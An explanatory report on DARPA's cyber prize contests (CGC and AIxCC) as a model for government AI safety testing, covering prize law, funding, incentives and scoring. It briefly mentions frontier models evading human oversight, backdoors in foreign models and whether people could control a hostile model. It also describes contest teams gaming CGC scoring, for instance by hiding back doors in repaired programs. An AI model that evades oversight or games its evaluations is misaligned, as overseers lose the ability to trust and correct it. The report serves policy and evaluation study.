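# DARPA's cyber prize challenges as a precedent for government-run AI safety testing

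## What DARPA's prize challenges are and where they came from

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It has run two public contests to build machines that find and repair software flaws with no human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) ran from 2014 to 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025. In both, DARPA set the problems, published the rules, scored the entries largely by machine and paid the top teams. Governments are now also concerned about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the methods for testing whether these models are safe are still crude. Can a government get better methods the same way, by setting a problem and paying whoever solves it?

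### Paying for a result

Government agencies award most public research money through grants or contracts. An agency asks for proposals, picks a team it trusts, and pays that team to attempt the work. A grant leaves researchers fairly free to choose their methods, while a contract requires them to deliver something specific. In both cases, the agency chooses the team before anyone knows whether the idea works.

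In a prize competition, the sponsor first publishes the result it wants and the rules for judging it, then pays whoever succeeds, including people it has never heard of. If nobody succeeds, the sponsor keeps the prize money, so the entrants carry most of the risk. In exchange, the sponsor has to define success exactly and in advance, which a grant officer can often put off.

DARPA was founded in 1958 to prevent technological surprise, according to Arati Prabhakar, its director in 2016 (DARPA, 2016). For its first 45 years it relied on its standard defence contractors, according to the article *DARPA Grand Challenge*, and it began offering prizes to the general public only when it wanted a self-driving vehicle.

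### The driverless-car races

By 2002 the US military had paid for more than a decade of work on driverless ground vehicles but had only a handful of slow, clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. So DARPA offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow in California to Primm in Nevada, in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off on 13 March 2004, but the best covered only 7.5 miles and no one won the prize. DARPA (2014) recalled that it announced a second race the next day, for which it doubled the prize to $2 million. That race drew 195 teams, and in October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. The third race, the Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007, took place at a former air force base in Victorville,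 California, where the vehicles had to merge, park and cross intersections among moving traffic. DARPA received 89 applications and invited 35 teams to a qualifying event. Eleven reached the final and six finished it. A team led by Carnegie Mellon University won another $2 million, on points for speed and for obeying California's driving rules. DARPA acknowledges that the effect of these races on the later driverless-car industry is hard to quantify, but they established the prize-challenge format within the agency.

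### From capture the flag to the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA based its first cyber contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), on capture the flag, a game played by security experts. The organisers write programs with hidden flaws, and each team tries to repair its own copies while attacking those of the other teams. In CGC, software played in place of people. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and repairs software flaws by itself, and could not intervene once play began.

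The contest opened on 3 June 2014 with 35 registered teams (DARPA, *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams*, 2014). On the same day DARPA released DECREE, a small Linux-based platform that the organisers had deliberately made incompatible with all other software. Every program in the contest was a binary (machine code that a processor runs, rather than the source code people write) built specifically for DECREE. Attacks that worked in the contest were therefore useless outside it, which made DECREE a safe place to teach machines to attack. The incompatibility also meant that finished systems needed further work before anyone could use them on ordinary software.

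By the end of 2014 the number of registered teams had grown to 104. After two dry runs, 28 teams reached the qualifying event on 3 June 2015, where their machines had 24 hours to work through 131 previously unseen programs. The top seven teams went on to the final. The finalists described in DARPA (2015) included a team of engineers from the defence company Raytheon, a professor and a postdoctoral researcher from the University of Idaho, and four people working out of a technology incubator in Athens, Georgia. A programme officer choosing among written proposals might well have passed over that last group.

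The final was held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, alongside the hacking conference DEF CON, on a network with no outside connection. DARPA's announcement at the time gave the playing time as more than eight hours, but its *CGC* programme page gives nearly twelve. The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a startup founded by security researchers from Carnegie Mellon. Xandra, built by a team from the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, came second. Mechanical Phish, built by Shellphish, a group of graduate students in Santa Barbara, came third, though DARPA's auditors did not settle that placing until 7 August.

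CGC, DARPA's first cyber contest, combined a prize with direct funding. Most teams entered on an open track and paid their own way. DARPA also ran a second track of seven teams that it had invited and partly funded from the start, much as it would have done under a grant. Three of those seven reached the final, where two finished first and second. Because DARPA had picked and supported these teams in advance, the prize alone may not explain their success.

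### The AI Cyber Challenge

Seven years later DARPA returned to the problem, because language models had learned to read and write code. It ran AIxCC together with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a government agency concerned about the vulnerable software that hospitals depend on. Four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported the contest. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest independent account in *SoK*, based on reading the code of all seven finalist systems and the organisers' database. They are not entirely independent, however, because many of them work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team.

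The main change from CGC was the software. AIxCC replaced the custom binaries with the source code of real open-source projects written in C and Java, and teams no longer attacked and defended against each other. For the semifinal, in August 2024, DARPA (2024) chose five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Zhang and colleagues count 42 semifinal teams, while DARPA reported receiving nearly 40 systems. Seven teams again advanced to the final, and they had a year to improve their systems.

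The final ran for about 143 hours, and teams could not intervene in their systems during that time. On 8 August 2025 DARPA announced that Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, had won (*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). Trail of Bits, a small New York security firm, came second, and Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, came third. Shellphish reached the final of both this contest and CGC, and Trail of Bits had been among the first teams to sign up for CGC in 2014.

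### A flaw, a proof and a repair

Both contests rest on a few ideas from computer security. Suppose a photo viewer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a picture's caption, then copies in the file's caption without checking its length. The missing check is a vulnerability. A caption longer than 64 bytes spills into neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can sometimes choose what spills over so that the computer runs the attacker's own instructions.

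Suppose someone makes a photograph with a 5,000-byte caption, and the viewer crashes when it opens the file. That file is a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that makes the program misbehave in a way a machine can check. The organisers can confirm the flaw by opening the file themselves, so they don't have to trust the person who sent it or follow that person's reasoning. This is much of what made the DARPA contests workable.

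A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, such as a single line that cuts every caption off at 64 bytes. It must also leave the rest of the program working, so a line that stops the crash by making the viewer refuse all photographs would not be acceptable. This makes a patch harder to check than a proof, because a repair can stop the bad file from causing a crash and pass the program's ordinary tests, yet still break something those tests do not cover.

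Fuzzing is the standard automatic way to look for such flaws. A fuzzer takes some ordinary photographs, changes bytes in them mostly at random, opens millions of the resulting files in the viewer, and keeps any that cause a crash. It usually works through a harness, a small piece of code that passes each input straight to the part of the program under test. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the program, but without that understanding it does poorly on software that accepts only carefully structured documents, because the software rejects nearly all the randomly changed files immediately. A language model can instead read the code, find the missing check and write the long caption on purpose. Most of the AIxCC finalists combined the two methods.

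Real cases closely resemble the photo viewer example. Heartbleed, a missing length check in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years until 2014. By DARPA's figures, it left about half a million secure internet servers open to theft. DARPA also cited an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and patches them. It ran both contests to shorten that delay.

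A synthetic vulnerability is a flaw that the organisers plant in the code, so they know the right answer, or ground truth, before the contest starts. A zero-day is a real flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. AIxCC used real software projects, so its entrants could find both kinds.

### Who tests frontier models now

Frontier AI safety evaluation means testing a highly capable model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers; harmful tendencies, such as evading human oversight; and safeguards that fail, as when a user gets the model to give help it should refuse. Testers can inspect the forbidden answer when a safeguard fails, but a tendency to evade oversight leaves no evidence as definite as a software crash.

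Companies run such tests on their own models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments should run them too, because developers' tests followed no common standard and tests bearing on national security require secrets that only governments hold. Britain set up its institute in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests leading models before and after their release. Among other things, it studies how far they can assist cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold and whether people could control a model that was working against them. One of its recent evaluations found that the best openly downloadable models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than AISI had measured through most of 2025.

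The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded by the standards of the field. It lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and in October 2026 HM Treasury added £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute has also moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. It already funds outside safety research through more than £15 million in grants, so a prize would be a new way to fund work it already supports.

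Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The evaluations of Chinese models that the centre published earlier in 2026 carry the name CAISI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

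On paper, the centre could set the problems for a contest, but its standing is shaky. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

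Congress may change this. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By early December there were three proposals that went further, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. For now, though, CAISSI has $10 million a year to spend, while DARPA set aside nearly three times that for the AIxCC prizes alone.

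## How entrants were paid and what they had to accept

An American agency needs legal authority to offer prizes, and two federal laws provide it. DARPA ran both cyber contests under the law that is open to every agency, so the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, could use it too.

### The two prize laws

The older law, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements* (section 4025 of title 10 of the U.S. Code), allows a few senior defence officials to award prizes for outstanding research and prototypes that could help the armed forces. The prize can be cash or a procurement contract. Congress put DARPA's director in charge of these prizes when it passed the law in 1999 and transferred the power to other defence officials in 2006, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

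The law sets no ceiling on prizes, but the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must approve any contest that awards more than $2 million in cash and any single prize worth more than $20 million. An amendment of 18 December 2025 doubled both thresholds. In December 2023, Congress used the same law to direct the Secretary of Defense to set up a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content. The authority for that competition expired at the end of 2025.

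*Prize competitions* (15 U.S.C. § 3719), the general law dating from 2011, lets the head of any federal agency offer prizes that could advance the agency's mission. The head must personally approve awards of more than $1 million. Before offering a purse above $50 million, the agency must notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days. The agency also can't announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the full amount or an outside funder has promised it in writing. Outside funders can include companies and charities, but the agency can't give them special consideration in return.

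DARPA's *Announcement of Competition Under the America COMPETES Act* (2013), which opened CGC, and its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) both cite this second law. A Commerce Department prize for AI safety testing would therefore need no new legislation, but all the prize money would have to be in hand on the first day, which is hard for a centre with $10 million a year. AI companies could lawfully contribute to the prize money, though the public might reasonably question a safety prize funded by the firms whose models it tests.

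### Terms of entry

Under the general law, only American citizens, permanent residents, and organisations incorporated and mainly based in the United States can win cash. DARPA let people of any nationality join a team if an eligible American person or organisation entered on the team's behalf and collected the money. This allowed Team Atlanta to include two Korean universities.

DARPA barred government bodies of every country from entering, along with anyone it paid to help run the contest. In AIxCC it also barred companies that had signed collaboration agreements with it, and their employees acting in their jobs. This was a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest and did little harm when the task was to repair Nginx. In a contest on the safety of AI models, the same rule would exclude the people who know those models best.

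Entrants carried nearly all the legal risk. They had to waive claims against the government for any loss, even one caused by its negligence, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The general law also requires entrants to carry liability insurance or show that they could pay for damage, unless the agency waives the requirement. But an agency can't make entrants give up claims over its misuse of their trade secrets.

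DARPA promised less in return. Under a footnote in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), winners would get trophies instead of cash if funds ran short, which seems to conflict with a law requiring the money to be in place before the announcement. DARPA could also cancel the CGC events or rewrite the rules of either contest at any time. It issued five versions of the AIxCC rules between August 2023 and March 2024, merging two rounds into one, raising the number of semifinal winners from five to seven, and replacing a planned track of research awards for small firms with cash prizes. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023), firms that had already applied to the old track had to register again but could reuse their applications.

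The government may not acquire rights in an entrant's inventions without written consent. In CGC, DARPA claimed no rights in self-funded teams' software, but it published the data their machines produced in the final. AIxCC required every team that took a semifinal prize to agree to release the system it built for the contest as open source. This requirement did not cover third-party commercial products the system relied on, or intellectual property that existed before the contest. The small-business prize had no such requirement, so a firm that went no further in the contest could keep the money without releasing its code.

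A sponsor that promises a prize to whoever comes first has to pay even if every entry is poor. DARPA guarded against this in AIxCC by requiring winning systems in the semifinal and final to score above zero and outperform a baseline built from the best publicly available tools. It offered prizes to "up to" seven semifinalists and "up to" three finalists, so it could have paid fewer.

### Where the money went

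In CGC, the seven teams on the funded track received what DARPA (2014) called seed funding. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) lists the expected terms as $750,000 for each of two year-long phases, through fixed-price contracts or similar agreements. Teams that failed to qualify did not receive the second phase's funding.

DARPA announced in 2015 that each of the seven finalists would receive $750,000 to prepare for the final. Under the rules, the four self-funded finalists won this money as a prize, while the three funded finalists were ineligible for the prize and received theirs by continuing on their contracts.

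AIxCC paid entrants in a similar way but in larger sums. DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each in March 2024, before any system had competed (DARPA, 2024). The top seven teams in the semifinal then won $2 million each, and three of them won more in the final.

| Stage | CGC | AIxCC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first scored round | Seven contracts, expected at $750,000 each | Seven small-business prizes of $1 million |
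| After the qualifier or semifinal | Four prizes of $750,000, and three contract extensions expected at $750,000 each | Seven prizes of $2 million |
| After the final | $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |
| Total | About $14.25 million | $29.5 million |
| Share that did not depend on the final | About 74% | About 71% |

The CGC total is an estimate because it assumes that DARPA signed every contract at the expected value. The University of Virginia's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* page lists an award of $719,144 from May 2014 to August 2016. The university was one of the two partners behind Xandra, so this is consistent with about $1.5 million for the whole team.

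The AIxCC total is firmer, since the published prizes add up to $29.5 million. Woeste, a member of the group that later helped to report the real flaws the systems found, gives a total of $30.5 million in *Hack to the Future* but does not break it down. The $1.4 million that the organisers offered after the final for putting the tools to use does not explain the difference, because adding it to the published prizes gives $30.9 million. The better figure to use is $29.5 million.

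The health agency ARPA-H shared this cost with DARPA. In *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, ARPA-H put its own commitment at $20 million, which covered both prizes and later work to bring the tools into use. It did not say how it divided the money.

Final rank didn't closely match total earnings because teams won so much of the money before the final. Team Atlanta won $2 million in the semifinal and $4 million for finishing first in the final. Trail of Bits finished second but also earned $6 million in total because it had won a small-business prize. Shellphish, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug won nothing in the final but still earned $3 million each, only $500,000 less than Theori, which finished third.

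### Why DARPA paid early

A pure prize pays only at the end, and until then someone has to cover salaries and computing. A defence contractor can do that from its own funds, but four people in a technology incubator probably can't for two years. Trail of Bits described the $1 million award as money to fund participation (*Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, 2024), and the $2 million semifinal prize can fairly be described the same way. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per engineer, it would employ ten engineers for the year between the semifinal and the final. DARPA also gave the CGC finalists remote access to its own computers while they prepared.

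The small-business award was legally a prize but worked much like a grant. Firms submitted a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages for a panel of government experts to score, and their systems did not have to find any flaws. Feasibility and technical approach each counted for 35% of the score, and the rest was for the abstract, the plan for releasing the code and the quality of the submission.

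Four of the panel's seven picks (57%) reached the final. If all seven entered the semifinal, only three of the other 35 teams (about 9%) got that far. But the award may have helped the four firms succeed, so the gap does not show that the judges could identify strong teams from their proposals. Team Atlanta, which won, and Theori, which came third, both entered through the open track without an award from the panel. In CGC the two best teams had been on the funded track, so the record of advance selection is mixed.

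### What a prize does to incentives

The economic case for prizes starts with private information, because applicants know their own chances of success much better than officials do. Suppose two groups send DARPA equally persuasive proposals, but one has a prototype that already finds flaws and the other is only good at writing proposals. An official awarding a contract may be unable to tell them apart. A prize that is costly to enter and pays only for success gives the second group a reason not to enter, so the official doesn't have to choose between them in advance.

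This works only if people judge their own chances reasonably well. Overconfident teams enter when they shouldn't, and modest ones stay out.

Prizes also lead teams to duplicate each other's work. If each team has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, ten teams give the sponsor a 65% chance of a solution and twenty give 88%. Going from twenty teams to 42 raises the chance only to 99%, though the extra 22 teams do as much work as the first twenty. If all the teams try the same method, their chances are no longer independent and the extra teams add even less. AIxCC's rules guaranteed some duplication by forbidding teams to share techniques with one another during the contest. The losing teams pay for most of this waste, so the sponsor hardly notices it.

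The size of the field affects effort too. In a simple model associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, a contest works like a lottery in which spending buys tickets. There is one prize, worth V, and each team's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. If a team spends x and its rivals together spend S, its expected profit is

V × x / (x + S) − x.

The team should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × S / (x + S)² = 1. With n identical teams, each team's rivals spend S = (n − 1)x in total. Substituting that into the condition gives

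x = V × (n − 1) / n².

For a $4 million prize, two teams would spend $1 million each, seven would spend about $490,000 each, and 42 would spend only about $93,000 each. Total spending would still rise, from $2 million to $3.4 million and then $3.9 million. The smaller team budgets matter a great deal when the sponsor wants one excellent system, because 42 low-budget attempts cannot be combined into a good one.

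The sponsor therefore faces a trade-off, because a larger field makes it more likely that some team has the right idea but gives each team less reason to invest in its own. Both DARPA contests dealt with this by admitting many teams to a relatively cheap first round and then cutting the field to seven before the most expensive year of work. I found no better explanation in the rules for such a sharp cut, though DARPA never justified it in these terms.

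The model is very simple, with identical teams that care only about money and are indifferent to risk. Real entrants also wanted publicity, publications and products to sell, which would increase their effort. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) found only limited information on whether federal prize contests work in practice.

### What an AIxCC entry was worth

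The semifinal and final prizes came to $22.5 million. Divided among the 42 semifinal teams, that is about $536,000 each. Was it worth entering?

Teams had about three and a half months from the official start on 29 March 2024 to the submission deadline on 15 July. Three engineers at $200,000 a year would have cost about $175,000 over that period. The average team could thus expect to receive much more than it spent, even before counting small-business awards or donated computing credits.

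But teams' chances differ, and an entry is worth much less to a weak team. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a team has a 2% chance of reaching the final and, once there, a 10% chance of third place and no chance of placing higher. Reaching the final would be worth $2 million plus 10% of $1.5 million, or $2.15 million. A 2% chance of that is worth $43,000, about a quarter of what the entry costs.

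Suppose a strong team has a 60% chance of reaching the final and, once there, a 30% chance of first place, 25% of second and 20% of third. Those three chances are worth $1.2 million, $750,000 and $300,000. Adding the $2 million semifinal prize brings the total to $4.25 million. A 60% chance of that total makes the entry worth $2.55 million, nearly 60 times as much as the weak team's.

Strong teams also reduce what the other teams can expect to win. If five of the 42 were this strong, they could expect to win $12.75 million between them, leaving an average of about $264,000 for each of the other 37.

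On these numbers, the prize attracts the right people, because strong teams have good reason to enter and weak teams that know they are weak do not. Weak teams that enter anyway will tend to be overconfident, have cheap labour (as a university group might), or want something other than the money.

The strong team still has a 40% chance of winning nothing and losing its $175,000. A large company can treat that as one bet among many, but a small group living on savings may sensibly refuse it, even though the bet is excellent on average. A pure prize therefore selects partly for ability and partly for having enough money to absorb a loss.

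A $1 million award in advance removes that obstacle, but it also weakens the sorting. The weak team would make a profit of more than $800,000 just by taking part. The sponsor can no longer rely on weak teams to stay out, so it needs judges to exclude them, which prizes were supposed to make unnecessary. DARPA limited the damage by making only seven such awards and keeping an open track, through which the eventual winner entered.

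### What the organisers spent

Besides the prizes, the costs included writing the flawed programs, building a secure arena, checking for cheating and staging the final. DARPA sought contractors for the CGC arena through a separate solicitation.

Washington Technology's *DARPA plans cyber capture the flag competition* (2014) lists some of the planned costs of running the contest. DARPA expected to make several awards, worth up to $2 million, for writing the contest programs, and one award of $1 million for controls and sensors to protect the contest's integrity. The article doesn't make clear whether the $2 million was for each award or for all of them together. These plans date from two years before the final and leave out computers, staff and the event in Las Vegas. Even if the $2 million was a combined total, the awards could reach $3 million, which equals most of the prize money DARPA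 paid the three winners of that final.

AIxCC had similar costs and some new ones. Its organisers planted flaws in real software projects, and they needed outside engineers to confirm real flaws before reporting them to the software's maintainers. They also ran an exhibition at the semifinal, which DARPA says drew more than 12,500 visits.

An agency that copies DARPA has to pay for organising the contest whether or not anybody wins. If no entry beats the baseline, the sponsor keeps the prize money but has already paid for the arena. An agency with a small budget might therefore find the organising harder to afford than the prize, particularly since outside donors may prefer to fund a prize that carries their name. The general prize law also allows donors to pay for design and administration. It requires the White House science office to report to Congress every two years on the staff and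 funds that agencies used to run each contest.

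## How the problems were built and scored

The organisers spent much of their effort making problems whose answers a machine could check. For CGC they wrote every program from scratch, and for AIxCC they copied real software and planted flaws in it. They also had to turn each system's results into a single score, which was harder than it looks. Under the scoring rules for the CGC final, an entrant that did nothing would have come third.

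### Programs written for CGC

The CGC programs ran on DECREE, an extremely simple platform. A program could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, such as sending data, receiving data or asking for memory, and it could not store files. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) names this simplicity as the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time. Entrants could concentrate on analysing programs and ignore the complications of a full operating system.

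Each program imitated a small network service and contained at least one planted flaw. Its author had to supply a reference proof, which is an attack that exploits the flaw, and a generator that could produce thousands of functional tests. Each test paired an input with a rule for judging whether the program responded correctly. For the photo viewer described earlier, the reference proof would be the picture with the 5,000-byte caption. The generator would produce thousands of ordinary pictures, along with what the viewer should display for each.

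Some of the 131 programs in the qualifier came with a short recording of network traffic as a clue to what the program did. Each system had to return a repaired version of every program and could also submit an input that crashed the original.

The final used 82 new sets of programs, and crashing a program was not enough to prove it had a flaw. One way to prove it was to crash the program while forcing two of the processor's registers to hold values agreed beforehand with the organisers, which represented taking control of the machine. The other was to read four consecutive bytes from a block of memory filled with new random data each time the program started, which represented stealing a secret.

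### The CGC scoring formula

The scoring had to satisfy four principles, according to Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, an account by members of the team that designed it:

- **Fairness:** entrants could use any method to find and repair flaws.
- **Resistance to collusion:** teams should gain nothing by conspiring, or by studying the scoring instead of the software.
- **Real-world relevance:** a repair that made a program unusably slow should score badly, because no company would install it.
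- **Automatic evaluation:** no part of the score could depend on expert judgement, because the systems would submit far more than experts could review.

For each program, the score was a product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation.

Because the organisers multiplied the three, a zero on any one of them wiped out the other two.

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1. The organisers included it because the easiest way to make a program perfectly secure is to replace it with one that does nothing. The score was the lower of two marks, one for passing the functional tests and one for performance. The performance mark depended on the largest of three figures, which were the growth in memory use, the growth in processor time, and a quarter of the growth in file size. In the qualifier, growth of up to 10% carried no penalty, and growth of 100% or more reduced availability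 to zero.

Security in the qualifier was 0 if the repaired program failed to stop any reference proof. Otherwise it was

1 + ½ × (R + C),

where R measured how well the program withstood the reference proofs, from 0 to 1, and C was 1 if it withstood every proof that rival teams had submitted and 0 if it did not. A repair that stopped all the reference proofs but fell to one rival's attack therefore scored 1.5.

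The organisers required at least one success against a reference proof to counter a trick they had found while trying to cheat their own formula. Because registration was open, a team could enter several fake teams whose attacks it already knew how to block, making its own program appear to withstand many attacks without being any safer.

A system's evaluation score was 2 if it had proved a flaw in the original program and 1 if it had not. Price and colleagues calculated how different strategies would score on one program if carried out perfectly. For the final, they assumed a game against a single opponent that did nothing.

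| Strategy | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and attack | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the qualifier, a system that returned the original program unchanged got a perfect 1 for availability. It got 0 for security because the reference proof of vulnerability still worked, and this made its overall score 0.

### Why doing nothing paid in the final

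In the final, seven systems attacked one another over 96 rounds. The organisers dropped the reference proofs because they expected systems to keep changing their programs, so an attack written for the original would soon stop working. A program's security score was now 2 in any round when no rival attacked it successfully, and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score rose with the number of rivals a system attacked successfully, so an attack that worked on two of the six rivals scored 1 + 2/6, or 1.33.

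Installing a repaired version also took a program offline for a round, with an availability of zero, while rivals could download the new version and search it for flaws. The organisers wanted to imitate the cost of downtime in a real business.

A system that did nothing could no longer score zero. In each round, each of its programs earned 2 points (1 × 2 × 1) if no attack on it succeeded and 1 point (1 × 1 × 1) if one did. DARPA multiplied these scores by 100 and added them up.

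fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, a pseudonymous analysis of the data DARPA released, calculated that a passive system would have finished with 258,500 points. That would have taken third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish, which actually came third, made a harsher assumption: once anyone had exploited a program, the passive system would lose points on it in every later round. The passive system still scored 255,678, about 1,200 more than Shellphish's own.

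Both calculations may overstate how well the passive system would have done. An attack may have failed only because every rival had already repaired the program it targeted, and that attack would have worked on a system that repaired nothing. Shellphish doubted that this happened often, because the winner, Mayhem, had repaired only ten programs and so remained open to most attacks.

This happened because successful attacks were rare. fuzyll put a perfect score at 568,800, or 400 points per program per round, which implies 1,422 chances to score. The passive total of 258,500 implies that attacks succeeded in only 259 of them, about 18%. Over the whole final, rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 sets of programs.

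Under these conditions most repairs lost points. A program that was never successfully attacked earned 2 points every round if left alone, while repairing it meant one offline round that earned 0, a loss of 2 points. If rivals were already exploiting the program, repairing it lost only 1 point in the offline round and gained 1 point in every round after that. The best policy was therefore to wait for a successful attack before repairing, but systems found such attacks difficult to detect.

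Shellphish expected attacks on about 70% of the programs because systems had crashed that share in the qualifier, so its system repaired nearly all of them. The team estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to the resulting downtime and would have come second if it had never repaired anything. Mayhem won even though it was offline for most of the second half of the final.

fuzyll thought the game's design was sound and that the result mainly reflected how hard the task was for the machines of 2016. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* added that the organisers could hardly have foreseen the result, because it depended on the scores that teams happened to achieve. Both points are fair. But the final was supposed to reward repair, and its formula gave credit for a repair only when some rival was good enough to attack the unrepaired program. When attackers were weak, the scores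 could not distinguish a safe program from a vulnerable one that nobody had managed to break.

The qualifier avoided this problem by testing every repair against a known attack. A passive team would have scored zero and never reached the final. Price and colleagues later suggested that using reference proofs in the final too might have given teams more reason to repair programs and shown their abilities better.

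### How entrants exploited the CGC rules

Before the contest, the organisers tried to imagine strategies that would win points without improving anyone's security, but entrants found some that the organisers had missed.

One team's attacks stole the secret bytes to score points, then sent the victim's processor into an endless loop. This could slow down every other program on the same machine and lower the victim's availability scores. The organisers had limited the number of attacks per round to stop teams from flooding each other with traffic, but a single attack of this kind could cause the slowdown on its own. Price and colleagues did not measure how much damage these attacks did.

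Teams also faced no penalty for failed attacks, so a few launched attacks constantly. One team's system guessed at the secret bytes whenever it had no real attack, and it guessed correctly once. At least twice, though, it replaced a working attack with a guess.

Other tricks relied on rivals being able to download repaired programs. One team added a fake flaw that was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals' systems wasted attacks on it. Several teams hid back doors in their repaired programs in case a rival installed a copy as its own, but no rival did. One reason for sharing the programs was to let teams exploit flaws that others had introduced by accident, but no team did so. Shellphish considered the repaired programs too dangerous to analyse closely because they could contain code designed to crash or slow down its tools.

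The performance rules caused the most trouble. Many programs were so small that using a little more memory could reduce their availability score to zero. To leave some slack, the organisers padded each program with a PDF file and a pointless calculation over its contents. Teams discovered during testing that they could remove both, and they used the freed resources for general-purpose defences that made flaws harder to exploit without correcting them. The performance penalty was meant to discourage such defences.

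DARPA kept the details of the performance formula secret before the final to make it harder to game. Teams had to infer it from practice sessions, and some got it wrong. Price and colleagues concluded that the secrecy was a mistake, because entrants can respond to a penalty only if they know what it penalises.

The measurements were also noisy. Team Shellphish compared the teams' availability scores in the first round of each program's life. All seven teams should have had identical scores, because no one could have changed the program yet, but the averages ranged from 0.982 for Shellphish to 0.999 for the luckiest team. Availability multiplied the rest of a team's score, so Shellphish calculated that swapping the two teams' luck could change their relative scores by 3.2%, more than the gap between second and third place.

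### Real software with planted flaws

AIxCC used real projects, so its organisers could not simply write programs to suit the scoring. They also had a problem that CGC never faced, because a language model's training data may include a well-known flaw and its repair. A system that finds the flaw might be reproducing the answer from that data.

Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers wrote most of the flaws in the final by hand, modelling them on past flaws without copying them. In the semifinal, fewer than a third of the planted flaws could be based on existing ones, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024).

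An entrant could also cheat by comparing the contest's copy of a project with the public version, since any difference might be a planted flaw. For the semifinal, DARPA replaced each project's recorded history with one large starting version, followed by a series of changes that its organisers had written or adapted. Some changes were harmless, and none introduced more than one planted flaw. A system had to trigger the flaw and identify the change that introduced it. DARPA thought this hid the flaws well enough to drop an earlier ban on comparing versions. For the final, it prohibited entrants from comparing the code with their own copies or looking for the organisers' writing style, and warned that anyone who did so would probably be disqualified.

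Preparing each project for the semifinal took a lot of engineering. For the final, the organisers built on OSS-Fuzz, a Google-led service that already fuzzes many open-source projects and supplies the tools to build them and the harnesses to test them. When an important project was missing, they worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add it.

The final had 48 scored challenges drawn from 24 projects, which ranged from libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. In 16 challenges, systems had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, they had six hours to examine a recent change, as a maintainer might before accepting new code. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They also asked the systems to judge whether 13 written reports of supposed flaws were correct; eight were genuine and five were false.

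Because the organisers had planted 63 flaws, they could count the ones that systems missed as well as the ones they found. They could not do this for zero-days, the real flaws that nobody had planted. A crash proves that a zero-day is real, but nobody knows how many others the system overlooked. The organisers awarded the same points for planted flaws and zero-days, and left some challenges without any planted flaw so that systems could look for zero-days alone.

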